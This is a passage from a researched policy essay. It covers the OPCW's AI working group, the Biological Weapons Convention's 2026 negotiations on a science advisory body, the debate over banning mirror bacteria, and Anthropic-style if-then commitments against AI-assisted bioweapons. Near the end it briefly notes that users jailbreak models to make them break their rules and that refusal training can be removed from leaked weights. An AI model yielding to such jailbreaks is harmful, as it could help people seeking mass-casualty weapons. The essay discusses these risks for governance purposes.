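- Three would use AI in inspection work, for example to process the declarations that governments send in.
- Five deal with the OPCW's own staff and tools. The last of these is to map the chemicals around known weapons.
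- Two would help member states, partly by pairing those with advanced AI skills with those that have few.

At least seven of the 16 are mainly about improving the OPCW's existing work, for example with a secure chatbot or simulated chemical plants for training. None would change the treaty or its schedules. The members also acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can only try to persuade the software companies.

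The OPCW's main study of AI concentrates on developments of direct relevance to the OPCW and its members, and leaves aside "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This was a reasonable choice for a group with one year and a practical audience. Diplomats are more likely to act on advice about tools that exist, and guesses about distant ones could have broken the group's consensus. But the study therefore contains little about capabilities that don't exist yet, where early warning would give the most time to respond.

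### What happened to the advice

On 10 March 2026 the Director-General told the Executive Council that the report was on the OPCW's website, but the board still had to adopt it and he then had to endorse it (OPCW). So more than two months after the group's mandate ended, its recommendations were not yet the board's official advice, let alone OPCW policy. The board's next session was due on 5–8 May.

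Member states had encouraged this work. In *Agenda Item 21* (2025), a statement to the conference that November, the South Korean delegation said it highly valued the board's attention to AI and chemical forensics. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the working group's analysis as purely scientific and technical and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

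### Does scanning change anything?

A sceptic can make a good case from the board's record. The board advised the OPCW to keep assessing AI in 2018 and to monitor it closely in 2023, and the first recommendation of the 2026 report is to continue monitoring it. Over those eight years the advice produced a workshop, a conference in Morocco, a research competition and a working group, but no new obligation for any government or company. The board did worse with the Novichoks, because it had nothing to say about agents that a former insider had described in print.

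The Chemical Weapons Convention depends less on scanning for new threats than an if-then commitment would, because it bans chemicals by purpose and needs no trigger to take effect. A new nerve agent made for use as a weapon would be just as illegal if the treaty's Scientific Advisory Board had never met.

The board can help inspectors and laboratories recognise unfamiliar agents, and there is some evidence that such preparation is useful. In April 2018, within six weeks of the Salisbury attack, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, although it was not on any schedule. After a board working group studied how to analyse toxins from living things, the OPCW ran its first trial test of laboratories' skill with such toxins in 2024 (OPCW). Less than two years later, five governments reported that a toxin of this kind had killed Navalny. The OPCW also has a network of laboratories,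 and by November 2024 it had approved 30 in 25 countries to analyse environmental samples and 18 in 14 countries to analyse samples from people.

These examples are all about working out what happened after an attack. Such investigations are valuable because a government that expects investigators to identify its poison has a reason not to use it. They don't help anyone find a small laboratory that is making an unlisted agent, and on that point the sceptic is mostly right. The recommendation to map unlisted chemicals could narrow the gap, but it faces the same difficulty that delayed the Novichok listing. If the OPCW published the map, it would be publishing a list of possible weapons. If it kept the map secret, it could prepare its own detectors and laboratories, but governments would have trouble agreeing in public to list the chemicals on it. Only a member state, not the OPCW's staff,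 can propose a listing.

This preparation also costs money. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising costs and worsening security might keep inspectors from completing the year's 210 planned industry inspections, and said that late payments had forced the OPCW to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025 (OPCW). Koblentz reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (October 2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The ban stays in force whatever the budget, but with less money for inspections and laboratories, a government that broke it would be less likely to get caught.

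## How the Biological Weapons Convention keeps up with new science

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, defines what it bans by purpose, much as the chemical treaty does. Article I forbids member states to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes, other biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective, disease-preventing or other peaceful justification. It also forbids equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. For example, a public health laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not far more than the tests could use.

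Article I of the treaty covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production" rather than listing banned germs, so it includes organisms that someone has altered or designed from scratch. Member states meet about every five years to review the treaty, and Article XII requires them to take new science into account. The first review conference, in 1980, came eight years after biologists first reported making recombinant DNA, and it concluded that Article I had been broad enough to cover recent developments. In 1986 the members declared that the article applies to artificially created agents as well as natural ones. In 2016 they reaffirmed that it covers all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields.

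These declarations create no new duties, but they make it hard for a government to argue that a new technique falls outside the ban. But Article I covers only hostile purposes. It already bans building a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not building one out of scientific curiosity, however dangerous the organism is.

### A ban without inspectors

The Convention has no counterpart to the OPCW's inspectors. Its only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva that organises meetings and collects governments' yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. The Soviet programme that used recombinant DNA went on for years after the treaty took effect, and nobody had the authority to inspect it.

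In the 1990s member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the convention. The talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Members did not put verification back on their agenda for 21 years.

The convention's member states had no standing scientific body. They reviewed new science mainly at their five-yearly conferences, with some shorter meetings in between. The programme for 2018 to 2020, reproduced in BWC Meeting of Experts (2019), set aside two days a year for this work. That is enough time for presentations and national statements, but it leaves little for scientists to study a question and write an assessment together.

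### How biologists scan for new developments

Published horizon scans give an idea of what a more systematic review would involve. One of the best known in this field is *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* by Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017). The participants looked for developments that were still emerging, could affect the whole world and were little known outside biological engineering. They proposed 70 topics and scored them privately, and the organisers used the scores to make a shortlist. The group then researched the shortlisted topics, discussed them at a workshop and scored them again in private to arrive at the final 20.

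The second round of scoring lets people change their minds after hearing an argument, and because it is private, a junior scientist can disagree with a famous one without repercussions. The method still depends on who is invited. A group drawn mostly from Britain and the United States will know less about laboratories elsewhere, and it cannot score a topic that no member has heard of.

Some of the 2017 choices look good in hindsight, though a few successes picked out afterwards are weak evidence that the whole list was good. The list included technologies for making vaccines quickly against new pandemics, about three years before companies used one of them, messenger RNA, against Covid-19. It also included automated tools for designing organisms, and the difficulty of controlling biological risks by species name once engineers can combine traits from several species.

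Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) made a more systematic check in conservation science. In *Ten Years On*, they reviewed 15 topics that a horizon scan had chosen in 2009. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Eleven of the 15 topics therefore had at least moderate effects, which is a respectable score, though some of the reviewers had also done the original scan. The count also leaves out important developments that the scan missed, and with weapons those are the most worrying errors. A false alarm takes a few hours of discussion, so it makes sense for a scan to include doubtful topics.

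Scientists have also tried out an advisory body for the Convention. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to assess how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation. The experts stressed the need for continuous review of AI's implications for biology (IAP, 2024). The organisers had chosen the subject beforehand, so the trial tested how experts assess a known development and can't show whether they would have spotted an unknown one.

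### The proposed advisory mechanism

The Ninth Review Conference decided in December 2022 to develop a mechanism that would review new science and advise member states. It assigned the design to a working group open to all members, which also had to deal with verification, international cooperation and several other subjects. The group had 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) set out a three-part mechanism. Delegates have since changed details but kept the structure.

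| Part | Who takes part | Meetings | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | Experts from any member state that wants to send them | Four days a year | Discusses scientific topics and reports to member states |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings of three days a year, and online when needed | Prepares the assessments |
| Temporary working groups | Specialists in a particular subject | For a set period | Answer a narrow technical question |

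The design is a compromise. Many governments want a seat in any body that discusses their science, but a meeting of more than a hundred delegations can't easily draft a technical report. The open group gives every government a say, and the committee, which is the same size as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, drafts the reports. Its members would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. In February 2026, delegates agreed to pay for the committee's experts out of the contributions that all members owe, according to CBW Events, which publishes daily accounts of the negotiations. That should make it easier for scientists from poorer countries to take part.

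The draft lets the mechanism review, assess and recommend, but leaves policy decisions to governments. It also encourages member states to do their own voluntary horizon scanning.

### What delegates settled in August 2026

By the time the working group met in Geneva on 17–21 August 2026, delegates were arguing about single words. The most important argument about the science mechanism was over how often it should report. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* records Britain objecting that a body meant to advise on emerging science would lose much of its value if it held five annual reports until a review conference. Panama said five years was too long to wait. Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of new science to the review conferences, and that nobody had changed it.

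A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group would report to member states every year, and each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also lists agreement on allowing temporary working groups for a specific time, on the paragraph about which topics the Review Group discusses, and on how to replace members who leave the Reporting Committee partway through.

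Several points were still open when the session closed:

- Delegates had not decided where the new bodies would have to act by consensus. In February some had wanted the experts' reports to be unanimous, though CBW Events noted that many of them would accept a report that set out the differing views.
- They disagreed about what the annual Meeting of States Parties could do between review conferences, such as steering the mechanism's work.
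- Most of those who spoke wanted the rules on choosing experts to mention fair geographical representation and gender balance. The United States wanted neither.
- They had discussed at length whether experts should declare conflicts of interest, without settling what would happen to one who gave a false declaration.

The dispute over unanimous reports matters most for the quality of the advice. If all 25 experts have to agree, any one of them can remove a warning or weaken it until it is of little use. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, scientific advisers from other international bodies said at an event during the August session that openly recording dissent in a report is often more useful. Governments can then see how many experts share a concern and why the others don't.

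At the end of the week the Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates that they had agreed 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks. More work remained than this figure suggests. Agreement on each paragraph was provisional, and any state could withdraw its agreement if the whole report failed. The remaining 6.5% also included the subjects that Meyer had set aside at the start because delegates disagreed so strongly about them.

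### Why agreement takes so long

The working group decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop it. That happened in December 2024, when most members supported holding a special conference to adopt the science mechanism and a second mechanism for international cooperation. Russia objected that the group's mandate didn't allow this, an interpretation few others shared, and the plan collapsed. Without that objection, the science mechanism might have started work before the 2027 conference. According to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), Iran is the other country that has blocked consensus in recent years, and it used such tactics to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences.

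Consensus also lets a delegation block one paragraph until others accept another. On 18 August, Meyer asked for approval of a sentence about who would lead the science mechanism. Russia said it would agree once others accepted a paragraph in a different part of the report, and it gave much the same answer about a list of reserve experts. Russia had a grievance, since other delegations had accepted that paragraph in informal talks and were now holding back. But uncontroversial sentences about science advice were delayed by an unrelated dispute.

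The second mechanism has caused more delay. In Article X of the Convention, member states promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Many developing countries care more about this promise than about scientific reviews, and they don't want to agree to the science mechanism without getting something under Article X. The two mechanisms have therefore advanced together, and in August delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions creating them would match.

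The science mechanism has become tied to a decades-old quarrel over trade. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell it to them, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. In August, India convened a small group, with the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, India described the resulting text as a delicate compromise that left some issues unresolved. The United States then said it wasn't ready to approve one of the paragraphs.

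Member states also disagreed about who could donate to the cooperation mechanism's proposed voluntary fund. The United States opposed accepting donations from anyone other than member states, which would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute in that case.

There is a reasonable case both for requiring consensus and for linking the scientific advisory body to other issues. A biological weapons treaty does little good if the countries most suspected of cheating leave it, and poorer countries have good reason to ask what they will gain from paying for another committee. But the combination means that a disagreement about export licences can block an advisory body that has very wide support.

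The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates on the opening day to reach consensus that week. They had not adopted the report as of 7 December. The Meeting of States Parties on 14–16 December is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. That conference would have to approve the mechanism before it could be created.

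Even then, the mechanism might start slowly. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) pointed out that one plan for choosing the committee was circular. The mechanism's chair would draw up the list of members for the review conference to approve, but the conference had to create the mechanism before it could have a chair. Meyer wanted the 2027 conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, because some might otherwise have to wait for the next conference in 2032.

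If the session fails, members may be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode. Individual delegates have already wondered about moving the work to another treaty. The obvious choice is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but has no equivalent of Article X, so a science body there would not need a matching mechanism for cooperation.

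### Would advice lead to faster rules?

When Meyer opened the August session, he gave an example of what an advisory body might review, citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said that the combination of AI and biology was creating security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine, and he worried about a gap between what the technology can do and what governments understand about controlling it.

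Article I already bans such a virus if somebody designs it as a weapon. The rules that might be missing are more practical, such as a requirement that companies making custom DNA check what their customers order, or conditions on grants for this kind of research.

An annual report could bring a discovery to governments' attention much sooner. If governments formally review science only every five years, a discovery made at a random time waits two and a half years on average, and one made just after a conference waits nearly five. A yearly review would cut the average wait to six months, plus the time experts need to study the discovery. That is a large improvement for AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

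An official scientific body would save governments less time than it seems, because they don't have to wait for a formal review to hear about new science. The programme for the August session, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included a briefing on mirror biology and another on AI and biological risk by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. An official body would add an assessment by experts whom governments had chosen, which a sceptical government would find harder to dismiss than a talk by an American company. It would also help small delegations, because some have only one person available for most of the session and few have a biologist.

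Even after treaty members learn of a danger, they can take years to agree on a response. The chemical treaty's scientific board did not prevent the long delay in listing the Novichoks. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention decided in 2022 to develop an advisory mechanism and cannot have one before 2027, although hardly anyone opposes the idea. Nothing in the proposal would speed up that kind of negotiation. If the annual meeting gets no power to act on the experts' reports, a collective decision about a discovery made in 2028 could wait until 2032, even if the experts report it promptly.

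Advice is more likely to speed up national rules. A health ministry or research funder can act on a report without agreement from Russia, Iran or the United States, and Article IV already requires each member to enforce the ban at home. A shared assessment might also lead several governments to adopt similar rules, so that a customer refused by a DNA company in one country couldn't order from a company in another. This would help, but it depends on governments that are willing to act, which often have scientific advisers already. So the mechanism would probably cut a few years from the time between discovery and warning, but do little to speed up international rules after that.

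How much it helps also depends on who chooses the topics. In the 2017 scan, the experts proposed topics themselves, which is how little-known developments got onto the list. Under the October 2025 draft, the review conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and experts or member states could then suggest specific subjects within them. A theme such as AI in biology would easily cover the viruses Meyer mentioned. A discovery that fits no theme would be harder to include, even though horizon scanning is supposed to find such discoveries. Text that delegates discussed in August would let the Review Group take up extra topics if member states approve. If that approval must be unanimous, a government could stop the experts from reviewing a field in which it was secretly working.

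## The effort to stop mirror bacteria before they exist

The Biological Weapons Convention would not stop a scientist from building a mirror bacterium out of curiosity. Since December 2024, a group of biologists, some of whom once hoped to build one themselves, has been asking governments and research funders to forbid it before anyone can.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one so that it fits over the other. Chemists call this property handedness, or chirality. With a few exceptions, cells use only one form of each molecule. They build DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones.

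Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. An enzyme that cuts left-handed proteins fits right-handed ones poorly, like a left glove on a right hand. Some small molecules, such as water and carbon dioxide, are identical to their mirror images, so they fit molecules of either handedness.

Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror DNA. In a mirror bacterium, all the molecules that have left- and right-handed forms would be reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life because it changes organisms a little at a time, and these molecules would all have to flip at once. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, write that scientists might be able to build one in the next 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that a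 concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring that date forward.

### What the 38 scientists argued

Thirty-eight scientists in 10 countries issued the warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). Most of them said they had doubted the danger at first. Their argument has several steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

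The argument starts with whether mirror bacteria could find food. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well in the laboratory on achiral nutrients alone, meaning nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. Chemistry works the same way in a mirror, so the mirror version of such a bacterium should grow on them too. The scientists also say that many natural environments, including the bodies of animals, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow. This is the firmest part of the argument, since it rests on experiments with ordinary bacteria and on symmetry.

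Immune systems recognise invaders largely through molecules that fit together, and the fit depends on handedness. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to alert one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibody production. The scientists infer from this that a whole mirror bacterium would meet only a weak immune response. That is a large extrapolation, because a bacterium contains thousands of kinds of molecule and nobody has observed how an immune system responds to a mirror cell.

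Ordinary bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. Biologists have observed the leaks, but the lethal infection is an inference that depends on the immune failure being severe.

In the environment, viruses called phages kill many bacteria by using the cell's own machinery to copy themselves. A mirror cell's machinery could not read a natural phage's genes, so the scientists are confident that the cell would be immune to phages. They are less sure about microbes that eat bacteria, and say only that mirror cells "may be resistant" to many of them. With fewer natural enemies, mirror bacteria might spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and crops.

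The scientists concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they did not estimate how likely this was. They thought that countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics could protect only some people and places, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. They also saw little to gain from building the organism, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it. They recommended that nobody create mirror life, even in a weakened form, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

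### Would a mirror bacterium survive?

Other scientists examined these inferences at a two-day workshop in Washington in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the views of individual speakers, who did not try to reach a consensus. Karl Thompson, a microbiologist, said that scientists lacked significant evidence for assessing the threat. Nicholas Adams, one of the chairs, thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism.

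Several speakers asked whether a mirror bacterium could survive outdoors and how it would compete with natural organisms for nutrients. Douglas Cameron noted that some substances cells produce are harmful in their mirror-image form. Speakers also raised survivorship bias, since biologists' ideas about how microbes spread come from organisms that exist today, while the fossil record is full of organisms that failed. Kevin Esvelt and Vaughn Cooper, who had both signed the 2024 warning, were among those who listed mirror bacteria's vulnerability to predators as an open question.

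The 38 scientists had anticipated some of this. They accepted that a mirror bacterium would be only as robust as the strain it copied and worse at finding food, but thought that having fewer enemies might outweigh these disadvantages. They added that a bacterium able to invade only a few ecosystems could still do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

Another criticism is about who funds the discussion. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that 11 of the 38 scientists advise, paid for the National Academies workshop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel held by a Geneva foundation that brings scientists and diplomats together, links the recent campaign to philanthropies concerned with human extinction and the far future. These ties are relevant, but they don't show whether the biology is wrong. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, Germany's Central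 Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings.

The sceptics have shown that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, not that it is unlikely. This uncertainty hardly changes the decision about whether to make mirror bacteria, because even a small chance of disaster outweighs a benefit that chemists can get in other ways. The probability matters much more when governments consider restricting other research to prevent anyone from becoming able to make them.

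### A hazard nobody can test safely

In the 1970s, European biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA using a mouse virus that did not appear to infect people. The obvious equivalent for mirror bacteria would be to build a weakened one in a sealed laboratory and expose mice to it.

Adamala and colleagues give several reasons against this experiment. Accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. A bacterium that needs a special nutrient can evolve to live without it, and people can make mistakes. Even if nothing escaped, anyone who had the weakened strain could remove its safeguards fairly easily, and other laboratories could copy the method. The experiment would therefore create the capability whose danger it was meant to measure. A reassuring result would also be limited evidence of safety, because tests on caged mice reveal little about how the bacteria would affect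 soil, oceans or wheat.

Scientists can safely test parts of the argument. Workshop speakers suggested exposing animals, or small pieces of laboratory-grown tissue, to mirror components to see how quickly immune systems respond and what happens after repeated exposure. A strong response would weaken one of the main steps in the warning, while a weak one would strengthen it. But components do not multiply or evolve, so neither result would show what a living mirror cell would do. The scientists' condition of "compelling evidence" is therefore very hard, though not impossible, to meet, so in practice they are asking for a ban with no end date.

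### From a warning to a funding rule

Scientists met several times in 2025 to discuss the warning. At a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. At later meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester, scientists discussed which research to restrict. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear "red lines" and suggested a global forum to define them.

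None of these statements binds anyone. Research funders have more power. Ireland (2026) notes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the EU, the US and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. After the warning, Britain's main public funder, UK Research and Innovation, took the small step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse (The Biologist).

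The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category, so an applicant can't avoid the ban by arguing that nobody has proved them harmful. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

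This rule binds anyone who takes the money, but it is not a general ban. According to the policy, stopping such research by all US organisations would require new legislation. Institutions with federal funding must report such privately funded work every year, while those without it are only "strongly encouraged" to apply similar oversight. A wealthy individual could still legally pay a private laboratory to attempt such research. The policy also does not cover purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government has listed as a concern.

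The US government released its new policy on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Three days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy response. That was already out of date, though the relevant part of the US policy is in a footnote and easy to miss. The new rules were due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review panels.

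### Where should the research stop?

Hardly anyone defends building mirror bacteria. People disagree about how early in the research leading to them a ban should begin, and how much useful work to give up for the extra lead time.

Mirror molecules are useful because the body has trouble breaking them down. A mirror-image drug may last longer and is less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Researchers are also interested in mirror molecules for medical tests, sensors and storing data in DNA. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts to learn how cells work. Their methods might one day help someone make mirror life, although they have no interest in it themselves.

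| Where research would stop | Cost to medicine and basic science | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At the living organism | Very small, since chemists can make mirror drugs without it | Someone could legally prepare all the parts |
| At a complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Small, since a drug needs only one or a few mirror molecules | Regulators have to decide how many parts make a set |
| At a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins | Moderate, since it could be a useful way to make large mirror proteins | Nobody knows how close it would bring anyone to an organism |
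| At the earlier tools, such as mirror DNA synthesis and synthetic cells | Large, since most current research depends on them | Harmless work would make up nearly everything it stopped |

Adamala and colleagues favoured stopping at the complete set of genes or proteins. They wanted governments to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. But they recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes, and thought much synthetic-cell research should continue.

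The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. At the Washington workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be a red line because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Joel Schneider replied, in effect, that there might be significant technical hurdles between a mirror ribosome and a mirror organism, and asked what the next experiment would be. James Smith, of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wanted unambiguous milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to choose measures (National Academies).

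The people who know most about these steps also have their own research at stake. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect that research even if it would help someone make mirror bacteria, and they want ethicists and civil society groups to take part in the decision. Gérard Escher, an adviser at GESDA, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a framework that tries to anticipate every danger.

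A ban on making complete sets of mirror genes or proteins, with a pause for review before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, seems the best of these choices. It would leave nearly all the medical research unrestricted. But the American policy mentions only the creation of mirror organisms, so officials would have to judge a proposal for a mirror ribosome under its general definitions.

### RAND's strategy for prevention

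Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, set out the most complete plan so far in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They accept the scientists' assessment and treat the possibility of such harm as enough reason to plan. They call mirror life an unprecedented governance challenge, with potential effects worse than those of pandemics or widespread war. That claim is stronger than the biology supports, since so much of the biology is inference, but most of their strategy would also make sense for a smaller danger.

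Some scientists may try to build a mirror organism despite the warnings. They might reject the evidence of danger, believe they can control the risk, or imagine they could use the organism as a controllable weapon. A release by an ally or a careless university would do as much harm as one by an enemy, so the strategy for preventing mirror bacteria has to cover everyone.

Kalra and colleagues say that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Reactive governance, which waits for harm, would therefore fail. They also think that adaptive governance, in which regulators adjust the rules as the technology develops, "provides little protection because there are few reliable early warning signs".

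They recommend that the United States work with other major scientific powers, above all China, on open research, shared risk assessments and early norms. An agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and it would make other countries suspicious.

The second line of effort is restraint among scientists at home and abroad. It would combine steps that reduce the incentive to build mirror life with monitoring, verification and early deterrence. The United States should avoid statements that might start a race and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. A country gains nothing by building a mirror bacterium to match a rival's if either one could spread everywhere.

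Laws and treaties take years, so RAND wants work on them to start now and proceed in parallel. It gives countermeasures a limited role as a contingency.

The claim about adaptive governance is the most disputable. On the GESDA panel, Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind welcomed adaptive governance as a way for oversight to keep pace with technology. There are also visible warning signs to watch for, such as a published mirror ribosome or the milestones that Smith asked for. RAND's own proposals for monitoring would be of little use without such signs.

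But a secret programme would not publish its milestones, and even a published milestone might come too late for governments to act on it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent four years designing an advisory committee and still don't have one. If going from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism took less than four years, an equally slow treaty negotiation that began when the ribosome was made would end too late. So RAND is probably right that governments should not wait for a warning sign before they start making rules. Its argument is compatible with starting with a strict rule and loosening it if safe experiments are reassuring, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA.

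### Does publicity make it more likely?

Anyone who wants to cause mass death can also learn of mirror bacteria from a public warning about them. The long technical report that the 38 scientists published alongside their article covered how someone might make mirror bacteria as well as the reasons not to. This danger may grow with time. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects further progress to make mirror bacteria cheaper and easier to create, which would let more people attempt it.

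The best reply is that keeping quiet about the danger had not stopped work towards mirror life. Scientists had warned about it in print as early as 1992, yet public agencies went on funding the work for decades. Funders can't turn down research because of a danger they have never heard of. The warning also gives a lone terrorist very little he could use, because building a mirror bacterium today would take a great deal of money and several major technical advances.

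That reply is a better justification for issuing the warning than for publishing the technical detail. Other scientists needed some of the detail to check the argument, as the German committee did, but future reports could explain the danger without explaining how to make mirror bacteria. Parker and colleagues want governments to take the lead in explaining the issue to the public, with careful analogies and messages suited to each audience. Governments also have to avoid making mirror life sound like a superweapon, which could attract interest from people who would misuse it.

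### Looking for mirror life with twisted light

*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a way to detect mirror organisms, proposed in November 2026 by researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham. A technician would add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure the light they give off. Light waves can twist like a corkscrew, and the direction of the twist can reveal the handedness of the molecules in the sample. Using several probes together should reduce false alarms.

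The researchers set out a principle and described how existing cameras and microscopes might be adapted to use it, but they ran no tests. Next they want to try some of the probes on ordinary cells. Scientists can develop the method without building a mirror organism, since the signal from a mirror cell should be the reverse of the signal from a natural one. This makes it one of the few parts of the problem that they can work on safely.

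The method assumes that mirror life would have the same chemistry as ordinary life, only reversed. It might also fail to detect a few mirror cells among the vast numbers of natural ones in a spoonful of soil. It could find a mirror organism only after somebody had made it, which is too late for prevention. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that mirror bacteria would be in the environment "basically forever".

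Early detection could still help doctors and farmers protect some places after a release. It might be more useful before a release, if countries agreed to a ban and let inspectors take samples from their laboratories.

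## Anthropic's if-then policy and its biology threshold

RAND wants governments to restrict mirror-life research without waiting for a warning sign. AI companies have mostly taken the opposite approach to the risk of biological weapons. They keep building more capable models and promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified level of ability. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first of these if-then policies in September 2023. It has revised the policy eight times since, and now promises much less about future models than it did at first.

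### An AI that stands in for an expert

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, illustrates the idea with the danger that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make one that could kill on a large scale, and most people who want one have no expert to ask. An AI model that could provide the expert's help would greatly increase the number of people able to make such a weapon.

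The commitment starts with a "tripwire capability", Karnofsky's term for a capability threshold. A model reaches it once its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Safeguards must then ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights.

Both safeguards are difficult to provide. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of talking to a model that make it break its rules. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. Karnofsky argues that a developer who can't provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to halt development once a model showed signs of approaching the threshold.

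The ideal test of the tripwire would measure whether untrained people with the model made and released more weapons than a control group without it. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky suggests several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism, which is informative but slow and expensive. A human expert could play a future AI over a chat service, and researchers could turn the transcripts into test questions. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

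A model that does badly on the cheap tests is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, so a low score can justify leaving the safeguards off. But a high score doesn't show that the model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. The tests therefore became much less useful once models started to pass them.

Karnofsky's best argument for the arrangement is that it can win support both from people who expect the dangerous capability next year and from people who think it will never arrive. The sceptics can sign the same commitment because they think it will require little more than some testing. The arrangement also helps a company plan, since its managers can estimate when a model might reach the tripwire and hire the security staff beforehand.

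### How the idea spread

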